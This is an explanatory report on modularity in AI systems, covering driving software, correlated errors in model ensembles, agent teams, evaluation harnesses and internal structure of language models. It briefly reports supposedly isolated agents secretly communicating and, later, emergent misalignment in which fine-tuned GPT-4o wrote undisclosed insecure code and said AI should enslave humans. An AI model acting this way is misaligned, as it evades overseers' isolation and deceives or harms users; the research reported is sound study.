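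At the other extreme, one network converts images directly into steering. Nvidia built an influential example, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski and colleagues, 2016). The company trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to copy human drivers' steering from about 72 hours of driving. It scored the result as

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6 \times \text{number of interventions}}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right) \times 100\%$$

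on the assumption that each human intervention would take six seconds. The car scored about 98% on a typical drive, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. That sounds close to perfect, but it works out at one intervention every five minutes. The network also had no list of objects that an engineer could inspect to find out why it had steered badly.

*Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an intermediate design called UniAD. It has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. The modules pass one another learned lists of numbers, which can carry more than a fixed set of labels, but each also produces output that people can read. After first training tracking and mapping, the researchers trained all the modules together to reduce the sum of their errors:

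$$L = L_{\text{track}} + L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{motion}} + L_{\text{occupancy}} + L_{\text{plan}}$$

Errors in UniAD's final plan can change how its earlier modules process the scene. Its planned positions averaged 1.03 metres from where a human driver had gone, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier camera-based system. But this test used recorded drives, in which the software's choices have no effect on what happens next. Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues (2023) showed that a very simple network could match such scores using only the car's own recent motion and a basic command such as "turn left", with no data about the road. UniAD's result is therefore poor evidence that it would drive better than the earlier system.

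Recent company accounts suggest that the designs are converging. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended the company's single network by arguing that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define. If birds are standing in the road, for example, a planner needs to know whether they are crossing or intend to stay, which an ordinary list of objects doesn't record. But he also said the network can produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of the car's surroundings, to help engineers find faults.

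Waymo's December 2025 account of its system describes almost the same compromise. The system's components exchange learned numbers and can train together, but they also produce explicit objects and road features, which the company uses for simulation and safety checks. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. This is strong evidence about the safety of the service as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the software's structure, because Waymo's choice of cities, sensors and operating rules could also reduce crashes.

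Readable output is useful for finding faults only if it reflects what determined the car's behaviour. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The company reports that the model planned up to 12% better in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. But the researchers had to train the model further to make its actions match its explanations more closely, which improved consistency by 37%. An engineer who relied on the explanations without checking for such mismatches could fix the wrong problem.

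In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a design that runs an end-to-end model alongside a simpler, more traditional driving system. A separate evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive when it judges that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise hands control to the traditional system. The evaluator is a router, like ChatGPT's, but has much less room for error because a wrong choice can cause a crash.

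## How a change or error in one component affects the others

A diagram can show an AI system's components as separate boxes even when they tend to fail together. Nvidia's backup driving system, for example, would be little help in low sun if it relied on the same dazzled cameras as the main system. To find out how much components depend on each other, engineers have to change one, or wait for it to fail, and see what happens to the rest.

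### Chains and votes

An agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time completes the task only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail.

Now suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. The vote is correct when all three are right or exactly two are:

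$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.97$$

This also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If all three models always get the same questions wrong, the vote is right only 90% of the time, and the second and third models add nothing.

Shared errors, by contrast, help the chain. The agent completes 95% of its jobs if all ten steps fail on the same 5%, but only 50% if no two steps fail on the same job. The vote can score anywhere from 85%, if errors always come in pairs, to 100%, if no two models miss the same question. Test results for each component therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about how well the whole system performs.

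One way to express the loss of independence is to calculate how many independent voters a group is worth. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where *N* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

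A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so replacing every model in a vote with a more accurate one may also make their errors less independent.

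Voting among a model's repeated answers works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model answers an open question five times, giving the correct number twice and three different wrong numbers once each, the correct number still wins. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this kind of voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

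Average correlation is still an incomplete guide. In the invented example below, two groups of three models each answer four yes-or-no questions. Every model answers two correctly, and in every pair of models, both are wrong on exactly one question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong in group 1** | A, B, C | A | B | C | 75% | 75% |
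| **Wrong in group 2** | A, B | A, C | B, C | None | 25% | 100% |

A perfect selector picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote or router can beat a perfect selector's score, which is 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The table shows that pairwise correlations don't determine that share.

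Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. Every model failed the same 17, so a system that chose among their answers could not have scored above about 95%. In a test of 15 models on easier questions, the best model scored 92.3%, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Four routers, which were trained or prompted to choose a model for each question, achieved no more than 9% of that possible improvement. One of them, a language model that read a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall. The limit applies only to systems that pick one of the models' answers, and a system that tests and repairs an answer can exceed it.

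### Entanglement

In ordinary software, a programmer can often speed up one module without affecting what the others do. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue that this is much harder when components learn from data. They call the problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose a model uses borrowers' income and postcode to predict whether they will repay a loan. If engineers correct errors in the income data and retrain the model, it will probably rely more on income and less on postcode. The postcode's effect on the predictions would then change even though nobody edited the postcode data.

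Components can also adapt to each other's mistakes. For example, one model might always predict a van's travel time ten minutes too low, while a second model, which uses that prediction to estimate delivery times, has learned to add the missing ten minutes. If engineers fix the first model, every delivery estimate will be ten minutes too high until they retrain the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that a series of such learned corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

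Voting systems have a similar problem. Suppose three models answer twenty yes-or-no questions. Model A misses three, B misses two others and C misses two more. No question gets two wrong votes, so the majority is always right. The developers then replace A with a model that misses only two questions, one that B also misses and one that C also misses. The new model is 90% accurate, compared with 85% for A, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 100% to 90%.

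Engineers can't allow for a dependence they don't know about. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Compilers can trace which pieces of code call one another, but tools that trace the flow of data are much less common. A design structure matrix based on code alone could therefore leave out some of a system's strongest links. AI agents can also create links themselves. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

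### Better components, worse systems

Retraining would fix the delivery estimates. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a harder case, which they call a self-defeating improvement. One model gets better on its own test, but a second model that uses its output gets worse, even after engineers retrain that model on the new output.

They explain how this can happen by splitting the second model's avoidable error into three parts:

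$$\ell(w,v) - \ell^{*} = \underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger},v) - \ell^{*}}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{\ell(w_H^{\dagger},v) - \ell(w^{\dagger},v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\ell(w,v) - \ell(w_H^{\dagger},v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here *v* is the first model, *w* is the second model as trained, ℓ is the second model's error, and ℓ\* is the lowest error any system could achieve. The best conceivable second model for *v*'s output is $w^{\dagger}$, and $w_H^{\dagger}$ is the best one of the type the engineers chose.

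A better first model can increase any of these terms. The upstream error rises if the new output leaves out something the second model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would make its output less useful for identifying breeds. The approximation error rises if the new output is more accurate but forms a pattern too complicated for the chosen type of second model to fit. The estimation error rises if the second model now needs more training examples than the engineers have.

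Wu and colleagues then tested a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of cameras, and two others used the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The distance model worked from disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same small error in disparity causes a much larger error in distance for distant objects. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 40 metres away has 10. Underestimating both disparities by one pixel places the near object about 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one about 4.4 metres too far.

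The original model learned to minimise errors in distance, and its replacement learned to minimise errors in disparity. On the chosen test, average error in disparity, the replacement was better (1.21 against 1.28). It had improved within 20 metres but become worse beyond that. Wu and colleagues retrained two types of detector on the output of each distance model and scored them by average precision, on which higher is better:

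| Detector | Original distance model | "Improved" distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The small losses on cars probably occurred because most of the cars were far away, where the new distance model was worse. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have impaired what Point-RCNN learned about the shape of a person. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new distance model helped both detectors. Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.5 to 34.2, but this was only about what it had scored with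 the original distance model and all the training data.

Training the models together, as in UniAD, can prevent some of these losses because the first model then learns what the second needs. But one model may serve several others with conflicting needs, and a company that rents its model from a cloud provider, such as one building an agent on GPT-6 Astra, usually can't retrain it.

### Errors in teams of agents

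Agents built on language models communicate in text, so they can pass on mistakes as easily as facts. Kim and colleagues, who found that the benefit of a team depends on the task, also compared how well different arrangements of agents limit the spread of mistakes. The revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, up from 180. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and limit on total text.

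The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent that checks the others' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has both a lead agent and some direct discussion.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning turns | "Error amplification" |
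|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column shows an estimate, based on records of the agents' text, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails 53% of its tasks. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and for the other teams the ratio is close to 1. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification alone did not significantly predict performance.

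The independent teams' poor results also aren't evidence against voting, since those teams never voted. The comparison does suggest that a checking step is useful, because agents left out information they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams but only 8.3% in centralised ones. But more connections also created more ways to fail. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments caused errors in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

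The most robust finding was that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but they did much better on financial analysis and much worse on planning. In one planning task in the game *Minecraft*, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. When a team divided this task among three agents, two of them did unnecessary work.

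These results come from 2025 models, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination. The equal budgets allow a fair test of the arrangement, but companies often use teams because they are willing to pay for more computing.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. For example, agents repeated finished steps or ignored what another agent had told them. Two design changes raised success by 9.4% and 15.6% with the same underlying model, so at least some of the failures were due to the system's design.

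Several studies from 2026 build on that list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* extends it to agents that keep private information and act for different people. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but they may never discover that another agent has the ability they need. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability because its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's forecasts until the agent with the correct minority view gave in.

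Discussion between agents can reduce the independence that makes it useful to consult several of them. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that working in a chain or a debate often made agents' successes and failures more correlated than when the agents ran separately, though the size of the effect varied by subject.

Measurements of individual agents can partly predict how errors spread through a system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured whether each agent corrected, passed on or magnified the errors it received, and then combined the measurements. As a simple example, suppose the first agent in a chain makes an error on 10% of jobs, the second passes on 80% of the errors it receives and the third passes on half. The first agent's errors then reach the final answer in 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, of jobs. Across six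 arrangements of agents, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with how vulnerable the systems were, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted vulnerability directly. All the tests used models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, so the method still needs testing on teams of different models.

### A model and its harness

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much a single model can depend on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from the standard harness, and its 99.9% from one that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

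| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but the gap is just as striking within each row. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. This matters because a player has to work out the game's rules from earlier moves. The 99.9% run, which used this second harness, cost about $18,800, compared with about $26,100 for the 62.7% run.

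OpenAI had already studied the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI sells the service that offers these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

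Other companies' models show similar gains. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 when both use the standard harness, but Opus 5 with the Strands harness beats Astra with the standard one. A ranking that gives only the models' names could therefore put either model first, depending on which harnesses were used.

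The harness's contribution to a score varies, so subtracting a fixed amount for it would not isolate the model's own ability. Preserving Astra's reasoning added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Every harness also determines what information the model retains, so no score comes from the model alone.

The right harness depends on what the rating is for. To compare two models, it makes sense to use the same one for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on that harness, was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. But a common harness still favours models that are good at keeping notes over those trained to rely on their earlier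 reasoning.

A customer deciding whether to use Astra needs a score from the harness they will run. Any developer can use the settings behind the 99.9% result, so that score applies to something people can buy.

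## Modularity inside a single trained network

Engineers set the boundary between a model and its harness, but usually nobody sets boundaries inside the model. Training adjusts all the parameters together, so a language model's grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of law could be in separate regions or spread across the whole network. Researchers have three main ways to find out. They can group the network's units by the strength of their connections, search for the smallest sub-network that can still do a task, or disable some units and see which abilities get worse.

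### Grouping units by their connections

The units, or neurons, in each layer of a network connect to those in the next. Each connection has a weight, a parameter that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated the neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm then divided the network into 12 groups, and they scored the division with a measure called the normalised cut:

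$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

For each group $X_i$, the numerator is the total strength of the links that leave the group, and the denominator is the sum of the link strengths at all its neurons. Like Newman's Q, the score depends on links inside and between groups, but a lower score means a cleaner division. Two triangles joined by one link score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If all six points are linked to each other, the same division scores 1.2.

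A few very large weights can create groups by accident. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the trained network divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies. Small networks for recognising handwritten digits started with scores of 10.2 to 10.4, not far below the maximum of 12, and nearly all divided more cleanly after training. Fewer divided more cleanly than their shuffled copies, and these were mainly networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Six larger networks that classify photographs divided more cleanly than about 99% of shuffled copies.

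To test whether such groups do different jobs, the researchers trained networks on pictures of two digits. In one task, the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half of the picture separately could help. Networks trained on addition scored better relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the first task, but their raw scores were no better, so connections alone are weak evidence that groups have separate functions.

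### Finding the smallest sub-network for a task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights and gave each weight a switch that either keeps it or removes it. They then trained only the switches, on a single task, to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

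The first term is the network's error on the task. The score $l_i$ increases with the probability that the switch keeps weight *i*, so the second term penalises keeping weights that aren't needed for the task. The constant α sets the size of the penalty. The weights that remain form the sub-network for that task. Reversing every switch removes those weights and shows what the network can do without them.

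In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. In another, networks had to compute two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. With only the first sum's weights active, one type of network scored 100% on the first sum and 1% on the second, the same as guessing. With only the second sum's weights active, it scored 2% on the first and 100% on the second.

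The network had learned addition separately in two different places, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks specialise but tend not to reuse their parts. This kind of modularity lacks reuse, one of the main benefits people expect from modularity.

These networks were tiny. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, applied a related test to five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that preserves a model's behaviour on a task. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers ran it on that phrase but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". They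 scored the circuit's faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_{\emptyset}}{m - m_{\emptyset}}$$

Here $m$ is the whole model's performance, $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_{\emptyset}$ is its performance when every connection gets the wrong phrase. The chosen circuit was the smallest that scored at least 0.85. For "keys … are", it contained only 0.71% of the model's connections.

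Circuits for different language tasks overlapped little, though they should overlap heavily if a model has a single part for language. Two circuits for grammar or word meaning typically shared 15% of their combined connections, while a language circuit and a circuit for reasoning or factual recall typically shared 11%. But the language circuits performed one another's tasks better than they performed the reasoning and recall tasks. The few connections they share may therefore account for much of their performance, in which case counting shared connections would understate how much the tasks have in common.

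### Disabling units to see what fails

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing scans of people reading sentences with scans of them reading strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same comparison on language models, with 240 sentences and 240 strings. They then disabled the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences. With those units disabled, one model, Mistral-7B, continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It finished the sentence normally when the researchers instead disabled the same number of randomly chosen units.

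Disabling language units harmed all ten models in this experiment, and disabling just 0.125% of units caused a clear drop in performance. The same method found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs in four.

Hanna and colleagues object that some neurons produce values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to pick these out, and setting them to zero can wreck almost any ability. AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand any task given in words. The experiment therefore shows that the units are necessary for language, but not that they are used only for language.

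Studies of grammar also found that disabling selected units had a larger effect than disabling random ones. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling a selected 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a smaller effect, with an average loss of 7.61% compared with 1.68% for random units.

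The broadest removal test so far is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. It covers 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activity by how much that activity affects the answer:

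$$\text{importance}_i \approx (a_i' - a_i)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are neuron *i*'s activity on the two versions, and *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. The study replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their values from the other version of the problem, then measured how much this harmed performance on every other task.

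| Type of task whose neurons they disrupted | Average loss of accuracy on other tasks of that type | Average loss on other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9% within a type and 2.5% across types. Formal reasoning dominates the within-type average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a type. Several of those tasks are also closely related, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. Weighting the four types equally gives a within-type loss of about 19%, still far larger than the loss across types.

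Shared vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, since problems about people use different words from problems about objects. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much older model that represents the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole result.

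The importance formula gives a score of zero to a neuron that behaves identically for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, even if the model depends on that neuron to read the question. The study is good evidence that different neurons determine the answers to different kinds of problem, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the network all the problems share.

The number of parts also depends on the method. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a small Qwen model into groups. With ten groups, one large group dealt with programming, but with twenty it split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

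### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts has boundaries inside the network by design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large block of neurons in each layer. In a mixture of experts, that block is replaced by several smaller or similar-sized blocks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, write the output for a token *x* as

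$$y = \sum_{i} \text{Softmax}\big(\text{TopK}(x \cdot W_g)\big)_i \; E_i(x)$$

The router multiplies the token's numbers by its own weights, $W_g$, to score each expert. TopK keeps the *K* highest scores, and softmax turns them into positive shares that add to 1. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and *K* is 2, the first two get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two don't run. The layer then adds the outputs of the chosen experts in those proportions.

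Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for any one token. Newer models activate a smaller share. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2026, activates about 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion parameters. Using only some of the experts saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of them.

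### Whether experts specialise by subject

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model may not specialise in subjects such as medicine or law, despite their name. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used almost the same mix of experts for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The router's choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it always sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts. *OpenMoE* (2024) likewise found little specialisation by subject in its model but a strong tendency to send particular tokens to particular experts.

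*OLMoE* (2024) found much clearer specialisation in a model that uses 8 of its 64 experts per layer. Random routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert, but one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers. The paper suggests that Mixtral's experts are alike because they all started as copies of one block from an earlier model. Specialisation by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 34 of 128 experts in a Nemotron model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with more than half in a Qwen model.

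Whether an expert looks like a specialist also depends on how finely one describes its work. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) identified, for each expert, the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped those features by meaning. An expert in one subject would have all 20 in a single group. In a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. A typical expert therefore covers a set of narrow and mostly unrelated topics.

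The training procedure may encourage such bundles. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses some experts, because the rarely used ones would learn little. If they apply the penalty to a small batch of text that is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical text across all the experts.

The router's choices also depend on the rest of the network. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router only does a linear calculation on its input, so tokens that earlier layers represent similarly will go to similar experts. On this account, the specialisation comes from how the whole model represents text, and explaining why the router chose an expert is at least as hard as explaining that representation.

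In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of the conflicting evidence by looking at neurons inside the experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each subject or type of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The neurons that mattered for only one subject were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also handled other subjects. Specialised groups of neurons therefore exist, but they don't match the division into experts. Deleting an expert to remove one subject would damage others and leave some of the unwanted subject behind.

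### Training networks to be separable

If the boundaries that emerge are inconvenient, developers can try to impose better ones. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a mixture of experts designed so that a user can take only the part needed for a subject such as mathematics. Because the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, the router first picks a limited pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. This method doesn't require subject labels. The researchers also spread the penalty for uneven use of experts over many documents, so that it no longer worked against the pools.

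They compared EMO with a standard model of the same design, trained on the same trillion tokens:

| | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five sets of benchmarks, all experts | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| Points lost when keeping the best 25% of experts for a subject | About 10 | About 1 |
| Points lost when keeping the best 12.5% | About 15 | About 3 |

The paper describes the two full models as equal, but EMO was slightly worse on four of the five sets. About one point is a small loss in exchange for a model that people can divide by subject. Both models have only 14 billion parameters, though, and the loss might be different in larger ones. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), a training objective that matched tasks to experts also gave much clearer divisions with comparable accuracy.

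A more radical approach is to remove most of a network's connections. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could trace how the sparse models did this through a handful of neurons and connections. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits that performed them were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, which for now rules out using the method to build frontier models.

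Developers can also reserve parameters for a capability that they may want to delete. In gradient routing, a method that Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, training examples on the chosen subject update only the reserved parameters, which developers can later set to zero. In late 2025 a team including Anthropic researchers used a variant to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model took seven times as many training steps to relearn biology as it did when a common method was used to suppress the knowledge after training. The variant made training somewhat less efficient. The separation was also imperfect because biology overlaps with chemistry and medicine, so someone still has to decide which related knowledge to sacrifice.

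### Changes that spread through a model

Evidence that a network has separate parts has to be weighed against cases where a narrow change has broad effects. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported one such effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

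The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The training had apparently taught the model something general about what kind of assistant it was.

This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour in one area can depend on its training in another. It is weaker evidence against modularity, because fine-tuning can change parameters throughout a network, and a modular system would show the same effect if all its parts relied on one shared component. OpenAI researchers later found signs of such a component. They identified a pattern of activity, associated with villainous characters in the training text, that grew stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

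Editing a single fact in a language model can change its answer about that fact without changing its answers about related facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that finds a layer that seems to store a fact and changes that layer's weights. It can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often fail to carry over to facts that follow from the edited one. For example, after an edit changes the name of a country's president, the model may give the new name when asked directly but still name the old president's wife as the first lady.

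The model probably stores the president and the first lady as separate facts, much as the small network stored two copies of addition. If it worked out the first lady from the president, the edit would have changed both answers.

Side effects on unrelated abilities are better evidence of dependence. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that a single ROME edit could sometimes ruin a model's performance on many tasks. Other researchers traced many of these collapses to a flaw in how people had implemented ROME, so the collapses are weaker evidence about the models than they first seemed. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues had already found that the layer that seemed to hold a fact was often not the best layer to edit. Locating a function with a test therefore doesn't guarantee that engineers can change it there without affecting anything else.

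### What outsiders can tell about frontier models

Outsiders can't run any of the three tests on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because each test requires access to the weights or to the activity of individual neurons. OpenAI and Anthropic have that access. Everyone else has to reason from open models, and even the basic design of the two closed models is uncertain. For example, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, but that doesn't establish that Astra is one.

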